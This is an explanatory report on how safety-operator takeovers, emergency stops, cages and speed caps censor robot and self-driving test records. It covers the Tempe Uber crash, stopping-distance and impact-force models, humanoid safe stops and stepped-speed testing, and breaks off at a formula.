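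The study is small, particularly for the experienced group. Its statistics also appear to treat the 108 responses as independent, although each person gave four, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The particular run affected timing more than expertise did. Still, the design is the cleanest way to compare operators, because in an ordinary test no two people face the same moment.

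### From noticing to acting

An operator who takes over late may have noticed the danger late, or may have noticed it early and waited. The takeover's timestamp alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Kang and Seo's off-road data make this possible because annotators also marked when each danger began. Each mark is the median of three people's times, so one unusually early or late judgement would have little effect.

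The distinction had a large effect on a hazard alarm that Kang and Seo trained on 163 events from six sites and tested on 142 events from five others. They set its sensitivity to allow about ten false alarms per hour of normal driving. When they trained it on the moment the danger became apparent, it detected 85 of the 142 events. Labelling the danger as starting one second later reduced that to 72, and training the same network on the moment of intervention reduced it to 34.

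Kang and Seo's explanation is that the footage just before an intervention shows a robot already in trouble. A network trained on it produces very strong warnings, and a few strong false ones use up the allowance for false alarms. The label accounts for only part of the good result, because Kang and Seo also gave less weight to events in which the robot had not started to tilt. Without this adjustment, the alarm detected only 45 events.

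The delay between noticing and acting also depends on the person. Two operators could notice a slope at the same instant but intervene three seconds apart. The robot with the extra three seconds would have more chance both to recover and to roll over.

### Trust, fatigue and other reasons to take over

Ordinary drivers describe a similar uncertainty. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta, which steer and brake but need a driver to watch constantly. Many had taken over because they expected the car to fail, and some could not tell whether it would have. "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened," one said. Another stopped the car manually about 80% of the time when traffic ahead slowed quickly, despite being pretty sure it would have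 stopped by itself.

Other takeovers had little to do with danger. Drivers switched the system off because they were in a hurry or enjoyed driving, or because a passenger disliked the jerky movements. Several were embarrassed by how the car behaved in front of other people, and one said most of their disengagements were to avoid making other drivers uncomfortable. These interviews can't establish how common each reason is, because the researchers recruited through Tesla forums and social media and 91% of the participants were men. Professional safety operators have training and instructions that Tesla owners lack, but they still have to consider passengers and other road users. A log that records only "driver took over" doesn't show which of these reasons applied.

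Trust affects both how readily drivers take over and how much they use the system. Some drivers kept the system on a "very short leash" in unfamiliar places, or didn't use it there at all. Others stopped using a software release after a few bad experiences and waited for the next one. If test drivers did the same, the worst software would collect the fewest miles, and its record would lack many of the failures that made people stop using it.

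Fatigue can lead people to turn the automation off or to supervise it less closely. Several tired Tesla drivers turned off Full Self-Driving Beta because supervising it took more attention than they had left, so those miles are missing from the record. A tired operator who is paid to keep the automation on may notice less and intervene less. The log would then contain fewer takeovers, which readers could mistake for an improvement in the car.

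### The Tempe crash

Discrimination and caution matter only if the operator is watching. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash in detail.

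The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous movements with each change, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, without alerting the operator, because the company worried about false alarms and unnecessary hard braking. The company relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

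The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The operator had completed Uber's three-week training programme, which included practice with dummies of jaywalking pedestrians. Company rules banned phones and required operators to keep their hands just above the wheel. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and blamed the crash mainly on the operator's distraction, which it described as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the automation on. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting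 a second operator in each car, and its supervisors rarely checked video from the driver-facing cameras.

Inattention makes a supervised record very hard to interpret, because the car is in effect unsupervised while the operator looks away, but those miles are still logged as supervised. The Tempe operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. If operator A in the earlier example missed a third of the alarming moments at random, the log would contain about 133 takeovers instead of 200, and about 7 collisions instead of 1.

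Complacency can make better software look worse. Suppose an update cuts dangerous moments from 20 to 10, and the operator, seeing fewer problems, catches 75% of them instead of 95%. The expected number of recorded collisions rises from 1 to 2.5. These numbers are invented, but the NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so a drop in the share caught is plausible.

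The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off the automation. A count limited to crashes with the automation engaged at impact would therefore have left this one out.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two operators in each car. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. These measures probably made the tests safer, but they also changed how operators supervised the cars, so results from before and after the crash are not directly comparable.

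### Making takeovers comparable

Written rules can bring operators' thresholds closer together. For example, a laboratory might tell its operators to stop the arm whenever the gripper is within 5 cm of a glass and still approaching. But people can't measure 5 cm by eye on a moving arm, and no list of rules covers every hazard. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not when the software had merely misclassified something, but an operator can't quickly tell which is happening. Rules also need enforcement. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it seldom checked. Even if everyone followed the 5 cm rule perfectly, the censoring would still be informative, because operators would still stop the arm when a breakage was most likely.

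An easier step is to record who was supervising, using a code instead of a name if privacy is a concern. Without this, an analyst can't separate a change in the software from a change in staff. If B replaced A in the week of a software update, takeovers would fall by 80% even if the update did nothing. Comparing companies by disengagement rate has the same problem, since each company has its own operators and instructions. But if one person always works nights or always drives the same car, an analyst who knows who was supervising still can't separate that person's effect from the effect of the shift or the car.

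Rotating operators across robots, ideally at random, breaks that link. It can also help estimate q. If A and B each supervised a random half of the testing and faced similar moments, the difference between their logs would come from their thresholds. A had 160 more takeovers than B and 4 fewer collisions, so about 4 in 160, or 2.5%, of the extra takeovers prevented a collision. A single operator's log can't provide this information about what would have happened without the takeovers.

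The 2.5% rate for A's extra takeovers can't be used to estimate how many collisions the car would have with no operator. If 2.5% of B's 40 takeovers had also prevented a collision, the car alone would have had 5 + 1 = 6 collisions, but the true number is 20. B takes over only when things look bad, so B's takeovers are much more likely to prevent a collision than A's extra ones. The difference between A's and B's collision counts could also be due to chance. With only six collisions in total, two equally cautious operators would split them at least as unevenly as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time.

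With many operators and robots, an analyst can fit a statistical model with an operator effect, for example

log(expected takeovers) = log(miles) + robot effect + operator effect

Suppose operator A supervises one car for 1,000 miles and takes over 200 times, while operator B supervises another car over the same distance and takes over 80 times. The first car looks 2.5 times worse. If other tests show that A takes over five times as often as B in the same car, the model predicts that A would have taken over 400 times in the second car, which makes the second car twice as bad as the first. Analysts often treat the operators as a sample from a wider population, which pulls the estimates for operators with few miles towards the average.

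The model works only if some operators have worked with more than one car. It also assumes that operator A is five times as cautious as operator B in every car, although an operator's trust often depends on the car. Most importantly, it predicts how often a typical operator would take over but doesn't show how many collisions those takeovers prevent.

A company could also show all its operators the same recordings, as Jiang and colleagues did, and measure when each would intervene. It could then compare how cautious they are without waiting for dangerous moments on the road. But people watching a screen know that nobody will get hurt, so they may wait longer to intervene than they would in a moving car.

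Finally, independent raters could judge video of the moments before each takeover. If the same raters assess every operator's clips, their caution affects all the clips alike and largely cancels out in comparisons. A team could end each clip before the takeover and mix in clips where nobody intervened, to avoid the hindsight that may have affected Kang and Seo's annotators. Video still leaves out some of what the operator sensed, such as a vibration or a car approaching from the side. Raters can also judge only how dangerous a moment looked, so someone still has to work out how often similar-looking moments end in a collision.

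## Emergency stops, protective stops and cages

A robot arm keeps moving after someone presses the stop button, while the signal travels and the motors brake. The distance it covers in that time can determine whether the log records a harmless stop or a broken glass.

### From trigger to standstill

When a person triggers the stop, much of the delay comes from the person. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) describes an earlier experiment in which people pressed a button to raise a robot and it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press the stop, and someone two standard deviations slower would have taken 1.42 seconds. Little of that time is spent moving the hand. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) reports that twelve men needed 0.11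 to 0.17 seconds to reach the button, depending on its size and position.

In Helander and colleagues' pilot study, nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth and pressed a button whenever it overshot its target. They reacted in about 0.4 seconds when the arm moved at 15 cm per second and 0.25 seconds at 45 cm per second, because the faster overshoot was easier to see. The men knew that overshoots were coming, so an operator several hours into a quiet shift would probably be slower.

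A light curtain removes the delay from human reaction but leaves the others. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) breaks the delay into stages for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in a small work cell. The curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, the safety electronics take up to 50, the wireless message up to 39 and the robot's computer up to 20. The robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to reach a balanced standstill, so the worst case is about 1.1 seconds. It would be nearly 1.3 seconds if the wireless message took the full 192 milliseconds the system allows.

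These figures are for a system working without faults. In *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open*, the robot maker Epson tells users to add 500 milliseconds to allow for a single fault, and to assume that each axis keeps moving until it hits its mechanical end stop.

### The three stop categories

The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops by what happens to the motors' power. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* explains how one large manufacturer uses the categories:

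| Category | Motor power | Use on Universal Robots' arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once, so the stop is uncontrolled | Faults and exceeded safety limits, some of which lead to category 1 instead |
| 1 | Kept on for a controlled stop, then cut | Emergency stop button |
| 2 | Kept on throughout, while the robot holds its position | Light curtains, scanners and similar devices |

The stop category varies by manufacturer. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compared three arms, and the strictest stop it used was category 0 on one and category 1 on the other two. A reader therefore can't tell from an "emergency stop" entry in a log how the arm came to rest.

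Using the motors to hold a robot arm in place can stop it faster than cutting the power. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) assumed that a stop by power cut would take 400 milliseconds. With the motors holding it in place, the arm stopped in less than 86 milliseconds on average.

The current standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025) includes a mandatory method for measuring stopping time and distance. According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, the companion standard for complete installations requires both an emergency stop and a protective stop, and by default it requires the protective stop to be more reliable. This fits Ding and colleagues' description of the emergency stop as a supplement to the main protection.

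### How far the arm travels

If an arm moves at speed v, the total delay before braking is t, and the brakes slow it at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose the operator takes 0.7 seconds to react, the robot takes another 0.1 seconds, and the arm brakes at 5 m/s².

| Speed | Travel before braking | Travel while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.01 m | 0.21 m |
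| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.03 m | 0.43 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.90 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.60 m | 0.40 m | 2.00 m |

If the table-clearing arm is half a metre from a wine glass when it starts to go wrong, and it begins to brake 0.8 seconds later, its speed determines whether it stops in time. At 0.25 m/s it stops 29 cm short of the glass, and even an operator who needs 1.42 seconds will save the glass. At 1.0 m/s it hits the glass at full speed after half a second, before braking begins. With the 0.8-second delay, the operator can save the glass only if the arm is moving slower than about 0.58 m/s.

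A laboratory could therefore run the arm at reduced speed for months, stop it 20 times and never break anything. At full speed, the arm might break a glass on most of those 20 occasions, even if the operator reacted just as quickly. The slow test still shows how often the arm heads for a glass, but it does not show that the operator could stop it in time at a higher speed.

If operators reacted faster to a faster arm, the gap would narrow a little. Cutting reaction time by 0.15 seconds, the drop between the slowest and fastest arms in Helander and colleagues' study, would reduce the distance at 1.0 m/s from 0.90 m to 0.75 m. Doubling the braking rate would save only 5 cm, while replacing the operator with a sensor that triggers the stop immediately would save 70 cm.

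People also move while a robot is stopping. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives an example in which a robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed that safety standards assume, covers 0.85 m in that time. In the 1.1 seconds that Ding and colleagues' humanoid takes to stop, the person would cover about 1.8 m, more than the width of the robot's 3 m by 1.5 m workspace. The humanoid may also be walking towards the person.

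### What a force limit hides

Suppose the arm has a protective stop that triggers at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. If the gripper presses on something and triggers the stop, we know the force reached 50 N, but not whether it would have levelled off at 55 N or risen to 300 N without the stop. The stop has censored a force, in the same way that a time was censored earlier.

If ten contacts would have peaked at 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 60, 90, 140 and 260 N, a stop at 50 N means the last four are logged as 50 N. The average falls from 70 N to 35 N, but the median stays at 35 N because the stop cut off fewer than half of the readings. The log also gives the right share of contacts that reached 50 N, which is 40%. A force limit is easier to correct for than a safety operator because the threshold is the same for every contact, like the 1,000-hour limit for the light bulbs. But the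 log doesn't show how the forces would have been distributed above 50 N, where injuries and breakages are most likely.

The recorded peak often exceeds the limit because the arm keeps pushing during the delay before it responds. If the limit is 50 N, the force is rising by 2,500 N per second and the arm takes 10 milliseconds to respond, the peak will be 75 N. The extra 25 N comes from the delay and the object's stiffness, so the peak does not measure the true strength of the contact.

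Raising the limit would reveal more only up to the sensor's range. *UR10e technical details* (2020) gives a range of 100 N and an accuracy of 5.5 N for the force sensor at the end of that arm. To measure a stronger contact, a laboratory would need a separate instrument, such as one built into the object the arm hits.

### Stops that cause failures

Stopping can also do harm. When the power goes off, the motors no longer hold the arm up, and it may sag before the brakes engage. A gripper that needs power or compressed air to hold an object will drop it. If our arm drops a plate on the wine glass after an unnecessary stop, the log contains a breakage that would not have happened without the stop. These failures raise the recorded failure rate, so they should be counted separately.

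The problem is worst for humanoids, which have to keep moving their joints to stay balanced. A walking humanoid falls over if someone cuts its power. RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a German university project, points out that locking the joints doesn't help, because the robot then becomes a standing pendulum. The robot has to stop under its own control, and a very abrupt stop can make it fall. If it has one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. ISO's safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots is still a committee draft.

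Ding and colleagues cut their humanoid's communications 12 times, and each time the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. With only 12 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

Larger studies have found many moments when stopping is unsafe. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated a G1 picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down. They triggered stops at evenly spaced moments, and about 28% ended in a fall or collision. Typically the legs stood still while the upper body hit something, because the stopping program moved the arms to a standard position without accounting for the surroundings. The risk was highest during picking and placing. In a separate test, more floor friction raised the share of unsafe moments from 30.5% to 36.8%, because the robot began to trip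 over its own feet when it braked.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping program that succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated attempts. This figure may be better mainly because they tested for falls and not for collisions with nearby objects. On a real G1, they triggered the stop near the most dangerous moment of five different motions, 30 times each. It failed 28 of 30 times in the hardest motion, about half the time in the second hardest, and one to three times in each of the other three. The harm from stopping therefore depends heavily on when the stop comes, and operators tend to press the button when the robot is already in difficulty.

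### Tethers and gantries

Many laboratories test humanoids under a gantry, an overhead frame with a tether that catches the robot if it falls. If the tether is slack, the log shows that the robot lost its balance, but not which part of it would have hit the floor or how hard. A tight tether can also hide the loss of balance, because it carries some of the robot's weight and steadies it. The gantry also keeps the robot away from stairs and kerbs unless someone builds them underneath. A force gauge on the tether would at least show when the tether was supporting the robot.

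Tests without a tether suggest what tethered tests miss. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a humanoid called PM01 fell after power cuts, trips and slips, and pressure maps showed heavy loads across much of its surface. With soft protectors attached, it fell more than thirty times in a row without visible damage. Such padding softens the impact but, unlike a tether, lets the robot finish falling, so researchers can see how it lands and whether it can get up.

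A fall can be harmful even if the robot gets up afterwards. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) describes pushing a G1 over on flat ground, off a platform and towards stairs. A version of the control program without vision sometimes got the robot back on its feet after its upper body had struck something unsafely. These falls would count as successes in a log that recorded only whether the robot ended upright.

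### What a cage removes

A cage prevents contact between the robot and people. If an arm works in a cage for 10,000 hours and injures no one, it might be harmless, or it might have injured someone in the first week without the cage. The record doesn't show which, because nobody was within the arm's reach during those hours. The rule of three can't put an upper limit on the injury rate either, since the number of hours of exposure is zero.

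Accident rates depend heavily on whether they are calculated per robot-year or per year that people spend within a robot's reach. Helander and colleagues cite an old Swedish study that found 15 accidents among 270 robots over two and a half years, or one per 45 robot-years. If people were within reach of these robots 1% of the time, and all the accidents happened then, the rate would be one per 0.45 years of exposure, a hundred times as high.

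Collins reports that relatively few injuries occurred while robots were operating normally. The risk was greatest when people programmed, maintained or adjusted a robot from within the arm's reach. Fences probably explain part of this difference, so the low number of injuries in normal operation is weak evidence about how many would occur without fences.

Some substitutes for a cage preserve more information. A light curtain, for example, can record each time someone crosses it. A team can also record the space the arm sweeps through and calculate how often it would have hit a person standing there. Sun and colleagues did something similar with objects, moving a real robot among virtual obstacles while a simulation checked for collisions. This shows when contact would have happened, but there is no real impact to measure.

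### What a stop log needs

A log that says only "stopped at 14:32" is almost useless for estimating what the stop prevented. Five further entries make it much more useful:

| Entry | Example | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Operator's button | Separate emergency stops from protective stops |
| Robot state | Arm extended, holding a plate, category 1 stop | Check whether the stop itself caused a drop or a fall |
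| Speed | 0.25 m/s towards the glass | Calculate the stopping distance at other speeds |
| Distance to the nearest object | 15 cm | Work out whether a later stop would have been in time |
| Reason | Arm was heading for the glass | Exclude stops that had nothing to do with danger |

It is easy to confuse what triggered a stop with the reason for it. In Ding and colleagues' cell, the light curtain stops the robot if a person walks in or the robot walks out. The handheld controls on Universal Robots' newer arms have a switch that the operator must hold in a middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, so the operator could have been reacting to danger or just had a tired hand. Operators should note the reason straight away, before they forget it or learn how the run was scored.

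The log should also cover the few seconds before and after the trigger. In the example, the arm was 15 cm from the glass when the operator pressed the button, but about 32 cm away 0.7 seconds earlier, when the danger first appeared. The 32 cm is the distance to compare with the 0.90 m that the arm would need at full speed. Recordings from different devices also need a common clock. Ding and colleagues used one to line up the electrical signals, the robot's own log and high-speed video, which let them separate the stages of the delay.

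Long and colleagues' hardware test shows why a missing entry matters. They didn't record the robot's pose, so they had to use the output of their own fall-prediction program to infer which of the 150 stops had ended in a fall. They then used those inferred falls to check the program's predictions. The 28 failures in the hardest motion are probably real, because the three easiest motions had only one to three each. But those smaller counts could easily be wrong by one or two, and a record of the robot's tilt would have shown which stops ended in a fall.

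## Estimating severity from tests at capped speed and force

If a stop comes too late, the harm depends on how fast the robot is moving and how hard it pushes. Simple physics gives a rough estimate of how much worse a collision from a slow test would be at a higher speed, but it can't predict failures that never happened in the slow test.

### The caps in use

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, has separate requirements for automatic operation, manual operation at reduced speed and manual operation at high speed, according to ANSI, the American standards body. Reduced speed, at most 250 mm per second, is mainly for people who program or set up an arm from close by, and isn't a general limit for arms that work near people. In the Universal Robots forum thread *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, one installer reports running unfenced arms at 650 to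 700 mm per second after a safety engineer measured the collision forces.

The new edition also creates a class of weak robots, Class I. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives its limits as moving parts of at most 10 kg, a top speed of 250 mm per second and a maximum force of 50 newtons. These are limits of the hardware rather than software settings. A test at speeds up to 250 mm per second therefore covers a Class I arm's full speed range, whereas a stronger arm tested at those speeds can run faster later if someone raises its speed setting.

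Under power and force limiting, a moving arm may touch people as long as the contact stays below certain forces and pressures. These limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that ISO (2025) has largely incorporated into the second part of ISO 10218, where an annex gives them as guidance rather than requirements. The standard covers workplaces with adult workers and excludes places open to the public, so it would cover our table-clearing arm in a factory canteen closed to visitors but not in a restaurant.

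Pilot programs for low-speed vehicles have a much higher speed cap. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) cites ISO 22737, a standard for automated vehicles on predefined routes that applies below 32 km/h. A vehicle has 2.4 times as much kinetic energy at 50 km/h as at 32 km/h.

### A simple model of an impact

ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot's, m_R, and the other is that of the body part it hits, m_H. The spring stands for the softness of the body, and its stiffness, k, is the force needed per metre of compression. If both masses can move freely, their combined resistance to being pushed together is the reduced mass:

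μ = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

If the two approach each other at speed v, the energy available to compress the spring is

E = ½μv²

At the moment of greatest compression, the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed, and the spring holds all of this energy. A spring under a force F stores F²/(2k), so ½μv² = F²/(2k), and the peak force is

F = v√(kμ)

Suppose an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper hits someone in the chest. The specification counts half the mass of the moving parts, or 10 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the chest, which are a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 kN/m. The reduced mass is then 8 kg.

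| Speed | Peak force | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 112 N | 0.25 J |
| 0.35 m/s | 158 N | 0.5 J |
| 0.5 m/s | 224 N | 1 J |
| 0.71 m/s | 316 N | 2 J |
| 1.0 m/s | 447 N | 4 J |

The force grows in proportion to the speed, and the energy grows with the square of the speed. The specification's limit for a sustained force on the chest is 140 N, which the arm reaches at 0.31 m/s. Every such contact in a test at 0.25 m/s would stay below the limit, but at 1.0 m/s the force of the same contact would be more than three times the limit.

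In this model the force peaks about 28 milliseconds after first contact, whatever the speed. A protective stop that takes longer than that to act can't reduce the first peak. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* found this in collisions where the object struck was free to move. A soft, pressure-sensitive skin lowered the peak force on one arm by about 40%, whether or not its sensor could trigger a stop.

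### Where the model fails

A hand lying on a table can't recoil when a robot arm presses down on it, so the analyst has to use the arm's full 10 kg instead of the reduced mass. The table below gives the resulting forces for the same arm at 0.25 m/s, using the specification's values for each body part.

| Body part | Limit for a sustained force | Peak force if free to move | Peak force if pinned |
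|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 120 N | 217 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 112 N | 125 N |
| Hand | 140 N | 52 N | 217 N |

Pinning the chest barely changes the force on it, because a 40 kg mass hardly recoils even when free, but pinning a hand quadruples the force. A blow to the face exceeds the limit even at reduced speed. *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration* (Byner, Clever and colleagues, 2022) extends the two-mass model to cover clamping.

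Motors can also keep pushing after the first impact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* reports 2,250 collisions between three arms and a force-measuring device, at speeds from 0.2 to 0.7 m/s. When the device couldn't move away, one arm usually bounced back, while another kept pressing with more than 140 N, the limit that applies after the first half second. Judging by the total push it delivered, one arm behaved at low speeds as if it had a mass of 60 kg instead of the 12.5 kg its design implied. If the motors add a roughly constant push, it makes up a larger share of the force in a slow collision than in a fast one. Scaling up a slow measurement in proportion to speed would then overestimate the danger at higher speeds.

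Padding can cause the opposite error, an underestimate. Suppose the arm has a pad with a stiffness of 3,000 N/m that can compress by 16 mm, figures that *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* uses for one commercial product. The pad can store at most 0.38 J. At 0.25 m/s it absorbs most of the energy, and the peak force on the chest falls from 112 N to about 37 N. At 1.0 m/s the pad compresses fully and the peak force is about 425 N, only 5% less than without it. An analyst who multiplied the padded result by four to match the increase in speed would predict 146 N, about a third of the modelled force.

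The model also does not account for the shape of the robot. A force that causes no harm through a broad, flat surface may cut skin through the edge of a knife or a broken plate. DGUV (2019), Germany's statutory accident insurance organisation, describes a permissible force that grows with contact area, because pressure is the relevant measure for small contacts. The 50 N limit for Class I robots is based on an assumed contact area of at least half a square centimetre.

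Neither the robot's mass nor the body's stiffness is constant. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) found that impact forces at the same speed varied by more than 100% across an arm's workspace, and were higher close to the base and near the table. The specification's formula overestimated the force in some places and underestimated it in others. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, approximates the body's measured curves of force against compression with several straight segments rather than one. If tissue stiffens as it compresses, the force rises faster than the speed.

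### From force to injury

Even an accurate estimate of the force doesn't show how much worse the injury would be. Paez-Granados and Billard drove a wheeled robot into crash-test dummies at three speeds. They scored impacts on the child dummy's head with the head injury criterion, which combines the strength and duration of the acceleration. They also estimated the risk of a broken shin from impacts on the adult dummy's legs.

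| Speed | Child's head injury score | Adult's risk of a broken shin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 10 | 7.7% |
| 1.5 m/s | 44 | 14.9% |
| 3.1 m/s | 549 | 33.2% |

In the simple spring model, the head injury score grows as speed to the power 2.5. Scaling up the score from the slowest test by this rule predicts about 170 at 3.1 m/s, less than a third of the measured score, which corresponds to a 14% chance of serious head injury. The injury probabilities are rough because they come from injury curves for car crashes, which the researchers had to adapt for the child, and from only one to three impacts at each speed.

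The simple model does explain why the robot's mass made little difference above 20 kg in their simulations. The child dummy's head has a mass of 2.7 kg, so the reduced mass is 2.4 kg for a 20 kg robot and only 2.6 kg for a 133 kg one. Lowering the speed would protect a child's head much more than building a lighter robot.

The fall after the collision was dangerous at every speed. In seven of 14 trials with the child dummy, the impact with the ground would probably have caused a serious head injury. A force sensor bolted to a table can't detect this danger. Tests with a dummy may overstate it, though, because a healthy adult can often regain their balance.

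### Failures that appear only at speed

The expected harm per hour at speed v is a sum over every kind of failure:

expected harm = Σ (rate of the failure at v × severity of the failure at v)

If an arm bumps someone's chest in a slow test, the impact model estimates how severe that bump would be at a higher speed. It doesn't estimate how often such bumps would happen, and some failures never happen in slow tests.

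Late perception is one reason that collisions at full speed can be hard to predict from slower tests. Suppose a wine glass comes into view when the gripper is 20 cm away, and the arm's camera and software need 0.3 seconds to register it. At 0.25 m/s the arm moves 7.5 cm in that time and can still steer around the glass. At any speed above 0.67 m/s, it hits the glass before the software has registered it. Tests below that speed would produce no collisions of this kind, so there would be no trend to extrapolate to a full speed of, say, 1.0 m/s.

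Grasps can fail just as abruptly. If an arm follows the same path in half the time, its accelerations are four times as large. A plate that slips from the gripper at 8 m/s² is secure when the motion peaks at 3 m/s², but slips when the same motion runs twice as fast and peaks at 12 m/s². Fast motions can also make an arm overshoot its target, or tip over a robot that stays upright in slow turns.

People also behave differently around a fast robot. Someone half a metre from the arm has two seconds to step aside if it approaches at 0.25 m/s, but only half a second at 1.0 m/s. Half a second is about how long people took to press a stop button in the experiment that Helander and colleagues describe. Bystanders who step aside prevent collisions much as a safety operator does, but their actions don't appear in the log.

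These failures cannot be extrapolated from slow tests alone. If the arm drops no plates in 500 slow runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% for the drop rate at that speed. Those results are consistent with a true rate of either 0.1% or 90% at 1.0 m/s. Fitting a smooth curve doesn't help, because the choice of curve then determines the answer.

### Learned robots at several speeds

*Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) shows how suddenly performance can drop. A simulated humanoid had to pick up a small parcel, turn it and insert it into a receptacle with 10 mm to spare on each side. The researchers sped up only the stages after the grasp. They compared a hand-written program with a neural network trained on the program's demonstrations at speeds from half to twice normal. Each ran 100 episodes per speed,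 from the same starting positions.

| Speed | Hand-written program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 99% | 91% |
| 2 times | 84% | 53% |
| 3 times | 0% | 0% |

At normal speed the two were indistinguishable. At double speed, 35 of the network's 47 failures were misaligned insertions, and only one involved the parcel slipping too far in the hand. The arm's joints typically moved at about 11% of their maximum speed, so checking the joint limits would have given no warning.

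More training data improved the network's success rate far more at normal speed than at double speed. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 297 raised the rate from 44% to 100% at normal speed, but only from 44% to 53% at double speed. A developer who tested only at normal speed would have greatly overestimated the improvement at double speed. The study covers one simulated task, so its numbers may not apply to other robots.

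Robots don't always fail more often at higher speeds. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) describes tests of a general-purpose robot program on 120 simulated tasks, with ten episodes each. The program's success rate rose from 46.2% at normal speed to 53.3% at 1.9 times normal speed, and was no higher at faster speeds. But episodes had a time limit, so running faster could turn a failure into a success without making the robot more skilled.

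Training on faster demonstrations may help for a different reason. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) found that real robots trained this way succeeded more often on some tasks than robots trained on the original recordings. It suggests that this is because they made fewer decisions per task, which gave small errors less chance to build up.

Developers may also have to change the robot's software before it can work quickly. *SAIL* (2025) reached up to 3.2 times the demonstrated speed on real robots, with a system that smooths the motion, follows its targets more accurately, slows down for complicated movements and allows for delays. Slow tests of the original software would then measure a different system from the one that runs at full speed.

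### A stepped-speed test

A team can raise the speed in stages. The five speeds in the table for the chest impact make reasonable steps, because the energy doubles from each speed to the next. At each speed, the team needs normal task runs to measure how often failures happen and deliberate collisions with a measuring device to measure how severe they are.

Nobody should be within reach of the arm during either set of tests. ISO (2023) has published methods for measuring contact forces and pressures in collisions, including requirements for the sensors and their calibration. The measuring device should be as stiff as the body part it represents, and the team should test it both fixed in place and free to move. The team should also test several positions in the workspace, including near the base, where Svarny and colleagues measured the largest forces.

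The software, stop settings and starting positions should stay the same throughout. Reusing the starting positions shows which situations become harder, as well as how many. When Enwerem and colleagues did this at double speed, only the hand-written program succeeded from 42 starting positions, and only the network succeeded from 11. A higher speed may therefore expose different failures in different robots, even if their overall success rates are similar. The team should count runs that exceed the time limit separately, to avoid the problem in the 120-task test. If the robot will work around moving objects, the test should have them move at realistic speeds too. *DemoSpeedup* included a test with a conveyor running twice as fast as in training.

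After 100 runs without a failure at one speed, the failure rate at that speed could be as high as 3%. Before raising the speed, the team should write down the forces it expects and the kinds of failure it has seen. It should also return to the slowest speed occasionally to check whether wear on the robot has changed the results.

### Fitting and checking a severity curve

A simple curve for the peak force is

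F = c × v^p

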